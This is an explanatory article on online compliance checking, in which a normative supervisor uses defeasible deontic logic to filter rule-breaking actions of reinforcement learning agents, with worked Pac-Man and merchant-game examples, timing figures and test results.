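# Online compliance checking: blocking rule-breaking actions one step at a time, and what this misses

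## What is online compliance checking?

A driver stopped at a red light who wants to turn right must first decide whether turning at that moment would break a rule. A red light means the driver can't go ahead, but some traffic codes permit a right turn when it is safe, so the driver checks both the light and the traffic.

Online compliance checking tests the actions available to a trained software agent against a set of norms before each move. "Online" means that the check runs while the agent is in operation, after its training. At each step, the agent sends a description of its current situation and its available actions to a separate program, the normative supervisor. The supervisor removes the actions that would break a norm in that situation. The agent then takes the remaining action that it has learned to rate highest.

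Since 2021, researchers at TU Wien in Vienna have developed the method for agents trained by reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which an agent tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to the resulting rewards and penalties. Most of their experiments use the arcade game Pac-Man. The agent, Pac-Man, moves through a maze and earns points by eating food pellets while ghosts wander about. Colliding with a ghost normally loses the game, but after Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers add a norm, not part of the original game, that forbids Pac-Man to eat ghosts, so an agent that has learned to hunt scared ghosts for points now has to leave them alone.

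### What the agent has learned

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), written $\langle S, A, P, R\rangle$. $S$ is the set of states. In Pac-Man, a state records where Pac-Man, the ghosts and the pellets are, and whether a ghost is scared. $A(s)$ is the set of actions available in state $s$. Pac-Man can stop, or go north, south, east or west where no wall blocks the way. $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The same move can have different outcomes because the ghosts wander at random. $R(s,a)$ is the reward, such as ten points for a food pellet, 500 points for clearing the maze and minus one point for each time step.

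A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. To arrive at a good one, the agent learns a Q-value for each pair of state and action. $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts on its policy from then on. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward of the first move counts in full, and a ten-point pellet that the agent eats on its third move adds $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$ points to the estimate. The trained agent takes the action with the highest Q-value:

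$$\pi(s) \in \operatorname{argmax}_{a \in A(s)} Q(s,a)$$

The Vienna group's agents learn these values with an algorithm named Q-learning. After each move from $s$ to $s'$, the algorithm corrects its old estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. In an invented example, the current estimate for a move is 4, the move earns 9 points (the pellet's reward minus the time-step penalty), and the best Q-value in the new state is 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the move's value based on this new evidence is $9 + 0.9 \times 10 = 18$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the estimate moves halfway from 4 to 18, to 11.

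The transition probabilities $P$ do not occur in this formula. The algorithm is "model-free", meaning that it works only from moves that have actually happened and never builds a description of how the environment behaves. Such a description would give the states that may follow any move and how likely each of them is. The agent instead has a single score for each move, which combines pellets, time penalties and ghosts. A high Q-value for going north may come from a row of pellets or from a scared ghost three cells ahead, and the value does not show which. A supervisor attached to this agent therefore cannot look up where a move leads.

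The fullest account of the method is a doctoral dissertation. In it, Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, writes the supervisor's intervention as a single change to the policy. For a set of norms $\mathcal{N}$, the agent chooses from a smaller set of actions:

$$\pi_{\mathcal{N}}(s) \in \operatorname{argmax}_{a \in A_{\mathcal{N}}(s)} Q(s,a)$$

$A_{\mathcal{N}}(s)$ contains the compliant actions, those that break no norm in state $s$. If there are none, the state is a normative deadlock, and $A_{\mathcal{N}}(s)$ contains the lesser-evil actions, which break the fewest norms. The supervisor does not change the Q-values. If the action with the highest Q-value is compliant, the agent takes it, as it would without a supervisor. Otherwise, it takes the action in $A_{\mathcal{N}}(s)$ with the highest Q-value.

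### Kinds of norms

Norms, in this line of work, may be ethical, legal or social. The method treats them all alike. Most of them tell an agent what to do or leave undone, and some only define terms:

- An obligation requires something, usually under a condition: when it is night, lock the door. In symbols this is $\mathbf{O}(lock \mid night)$.
- A prohibition is an obligation to refrain: do not go ahead at a red light.
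- A permission, in its strong form, is an explicit exception to a prohibition or an obligation: at a red light you may turn right if it is safe. (In the weak form, an act is permitted simply because no norm forbids it.)
- A constitutive norm lays down that one thing counts as another in some context: opening a certain file counts as violating a patient's privacy.
- A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only once another norm has been broken. The philosopher's stock example, due to Forrester (1984), is that you must not murder, but if you do murder, you must do it gently.

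The constitutive norm in this list connects a general rule to a specific action. Suppose a hospital rule forbids violating patients' privacy, and an agent is about to open a patient's file. The rule doesn't mention files, so it applies only if, under the constitutive norm, opening the file counts as violating privacy. Neufeld's definition of a normative system therefore has three components: constitutive norms; norms that oblige, forbid or permit; and some way of settling conflicts among them. A violation occurs when something the system makes obligatory is not the case.

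Norms can be checked step by step here because Neufeld considers only obligations that hold at every moment when their condition holds, such as wearing a helmet while riding a bicycle. For these, a single pair of state and action is enough to determine whether a violation has occurred, and a whole run of the agent complies if every pair in it does. The dissertation sets aside obligations to do something eventually, such as going shopping after your spouse has asked you to. No single moment of not shopping breaks that obligation, so checking moments one at a time could not detect a violation.

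### Why a list of forbidden states is not enough

The simplest way to constrain an agent is to list the states it must never enter. This works well for "keep out of this area", but norms are harder to handle this way, as the red light example partly shows. To judge one right turn, a program must combine the prohibition on proceeding, the permission to turn right when it is safe, a constitutive norm by which turning right counts as proceeding, and at least one more norm that says what is unsafe, for example moving within a metre of another object. Neufeld argues that nobody could write out every forbidden combination of state and action beforehand for an agent with very many possible states and an intricate set of rules.

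Norms also conflict. A driver must keep to the speed limit, but a parent with a dying child in the car ought to hurry to the hospital, so one norm has to outrank the other. In other cases, two duties conflict only because nobody can carry out both, as when someone is due at work and at their mother's birthday party at the same time.

Norms can also govern what happens after another norm has been broken. Neufeld illustrates this with a small game in which a merchant has to cross a forest to reach a market. The merchant must not enter dangerous areas, where bandits attack. If bandits attack, the merchant must negotiate, and unloading its goods counts as negotiating. The merchant cannot avoid one dangerous area but can avoid a second. The sensible reading of the norms is that it should cross the first area, hand over the goods, and go round the second.

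Neufeld tried to capture this in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds always, next or eventually along a path. Many methods for safe reinforcement learning use it. Neufeld worked out the demonstration by hand and did not train an agent under such a constraint. When the prohibition was written as "never be in danger", the merchant could not leave the area around its home, because every way out led through danger. When the prohibition was dropped and only the duty to negotiate was kept, the best path ran through both dangerous areas. Such a formula separates paths that satisfy it from those that don't, but it does not rank the paths that fail. Neufeld accepts that a system of several formulas, covering second-best as well as ideal behaviour, might do better, but knew of no way to use one in reinforcement learning. The example was built to expose this weakness,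 so it shows that the problem is real but gives little indication of how often it would come up elsewhere.

### Where the method comes from, and why the checker is separate

*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) introduced the supervisor as a "real-time compliance checker" that also logs events. The colleagues were Agata Ciabattoni, also at TU Wien, and Guido Governatori, then at the Australian research organisation Data61, who had helped develop the logic of obligations that the supervisor uses. The same four published a longer journal version, *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022), which described an "on-the-fly" checker and added tests with permissions and a contrary-to-duty obligation.

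*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) also used the supervisor to judge actions during training, so that the agent received a penalty for each violation and could learn to avoid it. To distinguish the supervisor's earlier use from this new one, the paper called it "online compliance checking", and the dissertation kept the term.

The designers' first reason for using a separate checker, instead of training the agent on the norms, is that norms change. Neufeld and colleagues note that if the agent has learned the norms as part of its policy, even a small change to them means training the policy again from scratch. With a separate checker, only its list of rules has to change. To turn their "vegan" Pac-Man into a "vegetarian" one, which may eat orange ghosts but not blue ones, they deleted one rule and did not retrain the agent.

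The second reason is transparency. A policy is a table or formula that yields actions, and when it yields a bad one, a person has little to inspect but numbers. The supervisor reaches each verdict by a formal proof from stated facts and norms, so a person can see which norm excluded which action. When no compliant action existed, the supervisor saved a description of the situation, and the team used these records to work out how Pac-Man had got into trouble and to write further norms to prevent it. However, the proofs only show why actions were excluded, so it is still as hard as before to tell why the agent preferred one of the remaining actions to another.

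The designers also wanted to avoid translating ethics into rewards by hand. Someone who trains an agent with penalties has to decide which actions to penalize and how heavily, and Neufeld found that much of the earlier work on "ethical" reinforcement learning gave little guidance on either. Filtering doesn't change the rewards or any skill the agent has learned from them.

The separation also determines what information the supervisor receives. In the Pac-Man experiments of Neufeld and colleagues, it received the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts were scared, and the list of available actions. It did not receive the positions of the food pellets, because no norm involved them. The programmers added a little knowledge of the game as constitutive norms. For example, because a ghost's next step is unpredictable, they specified that moving to where a scared ghost could reasonably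 end up counts as eating it. The check therefore extends one move ahead, but only in cases that a person foresaw and wrote in.

Neufeld calls the approach "somewhat naive" and says it can prevent only actions that are immediately problematic. A shield, by contrast, is a program computed in advance from a model of the environment, and it also blocks actions that lead to trouble later. In the earlier journal paper, Neufeld and colleagues acknowledged that some mechanism for planning ahead would be desirable, but left it outside the paper's scope. They describe their method there as an extension of work by Lam and Governatori (2013), with plans reduced to single actions.

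A run is defined as compliant if every step in it complies. Filtering one step at a time would therefore keep the whole run free of violations if every state the agent reached offered at least one compliant action and the supervisor judged every action correctly. But the checker uses only the current state, so it doesn't ensure that the agent reaches such states. An action can be compliant when the agent takes it and still lead to a state where every action breaks a norm.

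## How does the check decide which actions are allowed?

Before every move, the normative supervisor builds a small logical theory of the current situation and runs a theorem prover on it, a program that derives what follows from a set of facts and rules. If the prover derives that the norms forbid an action, the supervisor removes that action from the agent's list.

The supervisor runs inside the agent's control loop. One part of the agent's program works out where everything is and which moves the walls don't block, and sends this to the supervisor. The supervisor filters the list of moves and passes it to the policy. Neufeld and colleagues built the supervisor from two translators and a reasoner. The front-end translator turns the description of the state into facts, and the back-end translator turns the norms into rules. The reasoner then runs the prover SPINdle, an open-source program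 that Lam and Governatori presented in 2009, and reads the result.

For a state $s$ and a normative system $\mathcal{N}$, the theory has four parts:

$$Th(s,\mathcal{N}) = \langle F_s, R^C, R^O, > \rangle$$

$F_s$ contains the facts. $R^C$ contains the constitutive rules, and $R^O$ contains the rules that oblige, forbid or permit. The ranking $>$ determines which of two conflicting rules takes precedence.

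### From the state to facts

In the merchant game, each state comes with labels such as *attacked* or *has_ore*. If $L(s)$ is the set of labels that hold in state $s$, and $AP$ is the set of all labels in the game, then the facts are:

$$F_s = \{p \mid p \in L(s)\} \cup \{\neg p \mid p \in AP \setminus L(s)\}$$

Each label that holds is added to the theory as a fact, and each label that doesn't hold is added in negated form. If the merchant is carrying ore and no wood, the theory contains *has_ore* and $\neg$*has_wood*. A missing label therefore counts as false rather than unknown, so if the agent overlooks something, the theory contains an error. Neufeld and colleagues point out that in more complex applications the supervisor's reasoning will depend on how accurately the agent detects the features that matter to the norms.

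States in Pac-Man have no such labels, so the front-end translator creates them from the characters' positions. If Pac-Man is in column 2 and row 3, the theory contains the fact $\mathit{pacman}_{2,3}$.

### From norms to rules

The rules belong to defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means that the logic deals with obligations and permissions, and "defeasible" means that further information can overturn a conclusion. It has three kinds of rule, which Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, illustrates with birds:

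- A strict rule has no exceptions: $\mathit{sparrow} \rightarrow_C \mathit{bird}$.
- A defeasible rule holds unless something speaks against it: $\mathit{bird} \Rightarrow_C \mathit{fly}$.
- A defeater only blocks a conclusion: $\mathit{penguin} \rightsquigarrow_C \neg\mathit{fly}$. It stops the prover from concluding that a penguin flies, but it doesn't establish that a penguin can't.

The subscript $C$ marks a rule that yields a fact, and $O$ marks a rule that yields an obligation. "When it is night, lock the door" becomes $\mathit{night} \Rightarrow_O \mathit{lock}$. "Do not go ahead at a red light" becomes $\mathit{red} \Rightarrow_O \neg\mathit{proceed}$.

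To derive an obligation, the prover must find a rule for it whose conditions all hold. Every rule for the opposite conclusion must also either have a condition that fails or lose to a stronger rule. If the derivation succeeds, the prover reports $+\partial_O\, p$, which means that $p$ is obligatory according to the theory. Similarly, $+\partial_O \neg p$ means that $p$ is forbidden.

The driver at the red light needs four rules:

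$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathit{red} \Rightarrow_O \neg\mathit{proceed}\\
&\mathbf{O}(\neg\mathit{proceed}) \Rightarrow_O \neg\mathit{straight}\\
&\mathbf{O}(\neg\mathit{proceed}) \Rightarrow_O \neg\mathit{right}\\
&\mathit{safe} \rightsquigarrow_O \mathit{right}
\end{aligned}$$

Under the second and third rules, driving straight on and turning right both count as proceeding, so a ban on proceeding applies to both. If the facts are *red* and *safe*, the prover derives that the driver must not proceed and must not drive straight on. It would derive the same for turning right, but the defeater in the last line blocks that conclusion. If *safe* is not among the facts, the defeater doesn't apply, and the prover also derives that the driver must not turn right.

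A defeater can lift a prohibition but can't create a duty. The parent with a dying child in the car has a duty to hurry, and expressing it requires a second defeasible rule, $\mathit{emergency} \Rightarrow_O \mathit{speed}$, alongside the speed limit, $\Rightarrow_O \neg\mathit{speed}$. (A rule with nothing to the left of its arrow always applies.) The emergency rule must also rank above the speed limit. Without a ranking, the two rules would block each other, and the prover would derive neither duty.

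Neufeld writes obligations and prohibitions as defeasible rules even when they have no exceptions yet. Someone who later discovers an exception can then add a rule for it and rank that rule above the old one, without changing the old rule.

The back-end translator also adds what Neufeld calls "non-concurrence rules", which people wouldn't normally think of as norms. Because an agent can take only one action at a time, these rules make an obligation to take one action count as a prohibition on all the others.

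Other rules depend on the current state. SPINdle slows down as the number of rules grows, so the translator generates constitutive rules only for the current situation. The Pac-Man maze has 20 by 11 cells, two ghosts and five actions. Specifying which ghost positions are dangerously close to which move, for every cell Pac-Man might occupy, would take about 11,000 rules by a rough count that ignores walls. At most 50 of them apply to his current cell. A theory with fewer rules is also easier for a person to read afterwards.

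### A Pac-Man state worked by hand

Suppose Pac-Man is at (2,3) with no walls around it, and a scared ghost is at (3,4), one cell up and one cell to the right. The other ghost is far away. The only norm is that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.

The facts are $\mathit{pacman}_{2,3}$, $\mathit{ghost}_{3,4}$ and $\mathit{scared}$, and the norm is $\Rightarrow_O \neg\mathit{eat}$. None of these refers to north or south, so the prover can't yet connect the norm to a move. Neufeld and colleagues used two families of rules to make this connection.

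Range rules define when a ghost is close to a move. A ghost is "in north range" if it is at most one cell away from the cell that Pac-Man would enter by going north, counting steps along rows and columns. Each of the five actions has its own range. For the present state, one of the generated rules is:

$$\mathit{pacman}_{2,3},\ \mathit{ghost}_{3,4} \rightarrow_C \mathit{inNorthRange}$$

Strategy rules then carry the prohibition over to the move:

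$$\mathit{scared},\ \mathit{inNorthRange},\ \mathbf{O}(\neg\mathit{eat}) \Rightarrow_O \neg\mathit{North}$$

The distances for the five actions are:

| Action | Cell where Pac-Man ends up | Steps from there to the ghost | In range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | (2,4) | 1 | yes |
| East | (3,3) | 1 | yes |
| South | (2,2) | 3 | no |
| West | (1,3) | 3 | no |
| Stop | (2,3) | 2 | no |

From the facts and the range rules, the prover derives *inNorthRange* and *inEastRange*. From the norm it derives $\mathbf{O}(\neg\mathit{eat})$, because no rule supports eating. All three conditions of the strategy rule for north hold, so the prover derives $+\partial_O \neg\mathit{North}$, and in the same way $+\partial_O \neg\mathit{East}$. The strategy rules for the other three actions each have an unmet condition, so the prover discards them. The supervisor returns South, West and Stop. If north had the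 highest Q-value and west the second highest, Pac-Man goes west.

In general, the set of compliant actions contains every available action that the prover cannot show to be forbidden:

$$A_C(s) = \{a \in A(s) \mid Th(s,\mathcal{N}) \nvdash +\partial_O \neg a\}$$

(The sign $\nvdash$ means "does not prove".) With $A_{NC}(s)$ for the set of lesser-evil actions, the set from which the agent chooses is:

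$$A_{\mathcal{N}}(s) = \begin{cases} A_C(s) & \text{if } A_C(s) \neq \emptyset \\ A_{NC}(s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under this definition, an action stays on the list unless the prover can show that a norm excludes it, so an action that should be forbidden is allowed if somebody forgot to write the rule against it. The check also considers only the norms. If the ghost at (3,4) were not scared, no strategy rule would apply, and the supervisor would return all five actions, including two that might get Pac-Man killed. Only the learned Q-values would keep Pac-Man away from that ghost.

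### How knowledge of the game enters the rules

The range rules add knowledge of the game to the theory. They follow what Neufeld and colleagues call a "cautious" model of action, in which the supervisor treats a move as a violation if it could reasonably lead to one. So a ghost one cell away from the target counts as being in the target cell.

This rule doesn't use probabilities. If the ghost at (3,4) chose evenly among four open directions, going north would lead to a collision one time in four. If the ghost were already at (2,4), a collision would be far more likely. The prover returns the same result in both cases, and the theory contains nothing that would distinguish them.

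The theory also doesn't describe any state after the next move. It contains no facts about which actions Pac-Man will have once it reaches (1,3), or where the ghosts might be by then, so moving west passes the check even if it leads into a trap.

Even for a single move, the rules cover only the game mechanics that somebody wrote down. Neufeld and colleagues found a gap in a "vegetarian" version of the game, in which the blue ghost is the only one Pac-Man must not eat. Pac-Man and the blue ghost moved into the cell of a power pellet at the same moment. The game's code makes the ghosts scared as soon as Pac-Man has moved, and only then works out who eats whom, so Pac-Man ate the ghost. The ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the move, so the strategy rule did not apply and the move passed as compliant. The researchers compare this to an agent that commits to an action it believes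 is acceptable before circumstances change.

### Choosing the lesser evil

If the prover forbids every available action, the supervisor needs a way to compare them. For each action $a$, the first version of the supervisor adds $\mathbf{O}(a)$ to the theory as a fact, as though the agent were obliged to take that action, and runs the prover again. Facts override defeasible rules, so any norm that forbids $a$ now loses. SPINdle keeps a log that classes each rule as applied, defeated or discarded (a discarded rule is one whose conditions don't hold). The supervisor ignores the prover's conclusions this time and reads only the log:

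$$\mathit{score}(a) = \#\mathit{applied} - \#\mathit{defeated}$$

The actions with the highest score form the lesser-evil set. If there are several, the policy chooses among them by Q-value. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from the "economy principle" of preferring the norm that conflicts with the fewest others. The Indian philosopher Kumārila discussed this principle in the seventh century as a way to resolve conflicts among the commands of the Vedas.

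One example of the procedure comes from a state in a test game. One scared ghost was directly east of Pac-Man, and another was just round a corner to the northwest. Pac-Man could go west, go east or stop, and all three actions counted as eating a ghost. The northwestern ghost could reach the cell to the west, and the eastern ghost was already in the cell to the east. If Pac-Man stopped, the eastern ghost could step onto him. With a single norm against eating ghosts, the procedure had no basis for preferring stopping to moving.

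They then added a contrary-to-duty obligation: if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. They called this version "passive vegan" Pac-Man, and the new rule is $\mathit{eat} \Rightarrow_O \mathit{Stop}$. The theory also needs rules that lead from a move to the eating, because the supervisor now has to work out what happens if Pac-Man goes west. One such rule is:

$$\mathit{scared},\ \mathit{inWestRange},\ \mathbf{O}(\mathit{West}) \Rightarrow_O \mathit{eat}$$

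The ranking places this rule above the ban on eating ghosts. When the supervisor adds $\mathbf{O}(\mathit{West})$, the ban therefore loses. The eating brings the new obligation into play, and that obligation demands Stop. But Pac-Man can't both stop and go west, so the new obligation loses too. When the supervisor adds $\mathbf{O}(\mathit{Stop})$ instead, the ban loses as before, but the new obligation is satisfied. Counting these two norms alone and leaving out the helper rules, the scores are:

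| Action | "Do not eat ghosts" | "If you eat one, stand still" | Applied minus defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | defeated | applied | 0 |
| West | defeated | defeated | −2 |
| East | defeated | defeated | −2 |

With the new rule in place, the supervisor returned only Stop. It still recorded a violation because any action Pac-Man took would break the first norm.

The score gives every rule the same weight, so to make one duty matter more than another, a person has to add rules. For the person due at work and at their mother's birthday party, ranking the two rules would have no effect, because neither duty explicitly forbids the other. Neufeld instead enters the more important duty twice, so that missing work breaks two rules and missing the party breaks one. This works, but it makes the lesser evil depend on how whoever wrote the norms divided them up. Someone who writes a single traffic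 law as three rules triples its weight, perhaps without meaning to.

### Two definitions of a violation

So far, an action has counted as a violation only if the prover can derive a prohibition on that action. This is why the strategy rules run backwards, from a ban on eating to a ban on going north. The more natural way to write "jaywalking counts as breaking traffic law" is $\mathit{jaywalk} \rightarrow_C \mathit{breakLaw}$. With this rule and a ban on breaking the law, the prover can derive that a person who has jaywalked has broken the law, but it cannot derive a ban on jaywalking. The backward version, $\mathbf{O}(\neg\mathit{breakLaw}) \Rightarrow_O \neg\mathit{jaywalk}$, lets it derive that ban.

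The repair works for prohibitions but fails for some obligations. Neufeld shows this with the merchant, which must negotiate when bandits attack. If singing counts as negotiating, as unloading the goods does, the merchant may unload or sing but may not fight. This leaves aside, for now, the norm against entering dangerous areas.

To exclude fighting, the first version has to derive a prohibition on it. The obvious attempt is to pass the duty to negotiate down to the actions that fulfil it:

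$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathbf{O}(\mathit{negotiate}),\ \mathit{attacked} \Rightarrow_O \mathit{unload}\\
&\mathbf{O}(\mathit{negotiate}) \Rightarrow_O \mathit{sing}
\end{aligned}$$

Now unloading and singing are both obligatory. Because the merchant can do only one thing at a time, the non-concurrence rules use each obligation to forbid the other action. The theory therefore contains a conflict that the norms do not. Dropping the non-concurrence rules would remove the conflict, but then nothing would forbid fighting. The conflict arises because the duty is to "unload or sing", but a rule in this logic can have only one item to the right of its arrow.

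The later definition looks at what the agent has brought about. A violation occurs if the prover can show that something is obligatory and cannot show that it is the case. For each action, the supervisor adds the fact that the agent takes it, which gives a theory $Th(s,a,\mathcal{N})$, and collects the violations:

$$\mathit{viol}(s,a) = \{\neg l \mid Th(s,a,\mathcal{N}) \vdash +\partial_O\, l \ \text{ and } -\partial_C\, l\}$$

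Here $l$ is any basic statement in the theory or the negation of one, and $-\partial_C\, l$ means that the prover searched for a proof of $l$ as a fact and failed to find one. An action is now compliant if this set is empty, and the lesser-evil actions are those with the smallest set.

The constitutive norms can now take their natural form, $\mathit{unload}, \mathit{attacked} \rightarrow_C \mathit{negotiate}$ and $\mathit{sing} \rightarrow_C \mathit{negotiate}$. Whether the merchant unloads, sings or fights, the prover derives that the merchant must negotiate. If the merchant unloads or sings, the prover also derives that the merchant negotiates, so there is no violation. If the merchant fights, the prover cannot derive this, and the supervisor removes fighting from the list.

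With the norm against being in a dangerous area restored, every action involves at least one violation, because the merchant is already in such an area. Unloading and singing involve one each and fighting involves two, so the lesser-evil set correctly consists of unloading and singing.

The second definition also has a stronger guarantee. Neufeld proves that its lesser-evil procedure always picks the actions with the fewest violations, since it counts violations directly. He could not give a general proof for the first procedure, which reads the log of applied and defeated rules, because its result depends on how a person has translated the constitutive norms.

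Taken literally, however, the new definition requires proof that the agent is keeping to a prohibition, and whoever writes the rules must make that proof possible. If breaking the law is forbidden and a pedestrian waits at the kerb, the prover must be able to derive $\neg\mathit{breakLaw}$, or waiting counts as a violation too. A default rule such as $\Rightarrow_C \neg\mathit{breakLaw}$ would make this derivable, and jaywalking would override the default.

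Permissions also take more work. In the first version, a defeater lifts the ban on turning right at a red light. In the second, turning right still counts as proceeding, which is still forbidden, so the check reports the permitted turn as a violation. Neufeld avoids this by adding the agent's action as a defeasible conclusion instead of a fact, $\Rightarrow_C \mathit{right}$. The permission can then block that conclusion, and without it the prover can't conclude that the driver proceeded. But the driver did turn right, so anyone reading the derivation later has to know about this device to make sense of it.

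In the dissertation, Neufeld used the first version for the Pac-Man games, where its speed was useful over batches of a thousand games. Neufeld used the second for the merchant, because the first cannot express the merchant's duty to negotiate.

### How long a check takes

SPINdle's running time grows in proportion to the size of the theory, which is the number of rules plus the number of occurrences of literals (basic statements or their negations) in them. The first version runs SPINdle once per move, and in a deadlock once more for every available action. The second version runs it once for every available action at every move, but can then pick the lesser evil from results it already has.

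Neufeld and colleagues timed the first version on a laptop during the games with the ban on eating ghosts. The theory rarely had more than 50 rules. SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average to derive its conclusions, and 97 at most. In a deadlock, evaluating the available actions took 45.6 milliseconds on average and ranged from 15 to 114. Pac-Man never has more than five actions, and five runs at the average speed would take less than 6 milliseconds, so the extra runs alone do not explain the difference.

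The agent has to wait for the supervisor before every action. A millisecond per move is not a problem in Pac-Man, but Neufeld and colleagues expect the wait to be one where an agent must process large amounts of data very quickly. They recommend the method mainly for applications in which transparency and oversight matter more than speed.

### Violation reports

In a normative deadlock, the supervisor saves a timestamped report. The report contains the positions of all characters and the list of possible actions that the agent sent, along with the lesser-evil actions that the supervisor sent back.

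The supervisor keeps no memory of how the agent reached a state, so a person can submit the same state again and inspect the full theory and every conclusion the prover draws from it. Neufeld describes this as a way to troubleshoot the norms. If the prover forbade an action that should have been allowed, the person can trace the derivation back to the rule responsible.

Some norms depend on the past. In one variant, Pac-Man may eat ghosts freely once it has broken the ban. To handle this, Neufeld and colleagues added facts that stay in the theory from one move to the next, such as a record that Pac-Man has eaten a blue ghost. A defeater then uses that fact to switch off the prohibition. The agent's history can affect the check only through events that someone has decided to record.

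### Computing the answers in advance

Much of the prover's work is repetition. Two states with the same labels produce the same theory, and the prover derives the same conclusions from it each time. Neufeld therefore proposed a "normative filter", a table that a program fills in before the agent starts. For every set of labels and every action, the program runs the prover once and stores the number of violations:

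$$\mathit{filter}_{\mathcal{N}}(L(s), a) = |\mathit{viol}(s,a)|$$

During operation, the agent looks up its current labels in the table and keeps the actions with the lowest number. These actions are compliant if that number is zero, and otherwise they are the lesser evils. This gives the same result as the supervisor under the second definition, without running the prover.

The main difficulty is the size of the table. With $n$ labels there are $2^n$ possible sets, so ten labels give 1,024 sets and twenty give over a million, and each set needs an entry for every action. The program can leave out labels that no rule mentions, and a designer could drop combinations that never occur in the game. Labels such as "scared ghost in north range" would also keep the table small, whereas one label for each of the 220 cells where Pac-Man might be would make a table over all subsets far too large to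 be practical.

For the merchant, the program built the table in 484 milliseconds. The agent was learning from penalties for violations, so every training step had to be checked. Neufeld found that training over 500 episodes took 733 milliseconds with the supervisor and 3.3 with the filter. Over 3,000 episodes, it took about 4.5 seconds and 21 milliseconds. The filter reduced training time by about 99.5 per cent throughout, and even over 500 episodes, building the table and training with it took less time than training with the supervisor. However, the merchant's world is very small, and these are training times, so they don't directly show how much time an agent would save in operation.

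An agent that uses the table no longer produces a proof at each step. Neufeld suggests that a reporting module could start the supervisor again whenever the agent picks an action with a number above zero, to produce a violation report for that state alone.

The filter is inspired by shields, but unlike a shield's, its calculation does not follow the environment from state to state. Each entry in the table is the number of norms that an action breaks under the current labels. For the move west from (2,3), that number is zero, regardless of what could happen in later states.

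## How well did it prevent violations in tests?

The Vienna group tested online compliance checking in the merchant game and in Pac-Man. With the check running, the merchant followed its norms as far as the map allowed. A Pac-Man agent that had learned to hunt ghosts ate 43 in a thousand games with the check, compared with about 1,740 without it.

### Two runs of the merchant

The merchant earns rewards for extracting wood from trees and ore from rocks, picking them up, and delivering them to the market. Neufeld trained it over 8,000 games without any norms, and it learned to collect as much as it could on the way. This version of the game has no randomness, so a trained merchant under fixed norms always takes the same path, and one game for each set of norms was enough.

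The first set of rules required the merchant to be environmentally friendly. Extracting wood from a tree and picking wood up both counted as deforestation, which counted as unfriendly to the environment, but a merchant carrying no wood could take some. With the check running, the merchant took the first piece of wood it came to, left all the other trees alone and collected ore instead.

The second, "pacifist" set of norms required the merchant to avoid danger, but to negotiate if attacked. Neufeld had failed to capture these norms in temporal logic. The merchant entered the first dangerous area, which it could not avoid, and unloaded its goods when the bandits attacked. It then went around the second area, although the route through it offered more resources.

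The map made the second choice fairly easy. When a dangerous area lay directly to the east, the merchant's state had a label for it, and under a rule, going east then counted as entering danger. The merchant could still take the safe route at that point. The two runs show that the check can handle an exception and a contrary-to-duty obligation, but a failure rate can't be estimated from two fixed paths.

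### A thousand games of "vegan" Pac-Man

In Pac-Man, the ghosts wander at random, so the group could measure how often the check failed. The maze contains 97 food pellets, two power pellets, a blue ghost and an orange ghost. The highest possible score is 2,170 points, or 1,370 if Pac-Man eats no ghosts.

This game has too many states for a table with a separate Q-value for each state and action. The agent instead estimates the Q-value as a weighted sum of a few features, and learns the weights. Neufeld and colleagues trained two agents this way, for 250 games each. The "safe" agent used three features:

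$$Q_\theta(s,a) = \theta_1 f_1(s,a) + \theta_2 f_2(s,a) + \theta_3 f_3(s,a)$$

Here $f_1$ is the distance to the nearest food pellet, $f_2$ records whether the move eats a pellet, and $f_3$ is the number of ghosts one step away. Because $f_3$ counts scared and ordinary ghosts alike, this agent learned to avoid both. The "hungry" agent had separate features for the two kinds, so it learned to flee from ordinary ghosts and hunt scared ones. A third agent moved at random.

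Each agent played 1,000 games without the check and 1,000 with it, under the single norm that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts:

| Agent | Check | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | no | 0% | −445.44 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Random | yes | 0% | −449.13 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Safe | no | 90.5% | 1,208.11 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| Safe | yes | 91.4% | 1,216.67 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
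| Hungry | no | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Hungry | yes | 90.7% | 1,209.86 | 0.023 | 0.02 |

The hungry agent is the hardest test, because its policy works against the norm. The check reduced the number of ghosts it ate by about 97.5 per cent, and at least 95 per cent of its games passed without a violation. It won as often as before. Its average score fell by about 400 points, mostly because it no longer collected the 200-point bonuses for ghosts. The safe agent rarely ate ghosts in the first place, and the check reduced its total from about 67 to 20. The small rise in its win rate is within what chance would produce over a thousand games. (In a much smaller maze, the check did cost the agent many wins.)

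Even with the check, the hungry agent ate about twice as many ghosts as the safe one. This is probably because its unchanged Q-values still favour moving towards scared ghosts, and the check intervenes only when the agent could eat one on its next move.

These figures describe one trained agent of each kind in one maze. A thousand games show how reliably a particular agent behaves, but not how much the result would vary if the group retrained it. The supervisor received the ghosts' exact positions from the game, so the tests involved no perception errors. The ban applied for only a small part of each game, because the maze has only two power pellets and each scares the ghosts for 40 frames in this version of Pac-Man.

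An earlier, smaller test gave a more favourable result. In their first paper, Neufeld and colleagues ran the hungry agent with the check for 100 games. It ate no ghosts, and they reported full compliance. But an agent that commits violations in up to about 3 per cent of games could plausibly play 100 games without one. The agent in that test had also had less training, so the difference may not be due to chance alone.

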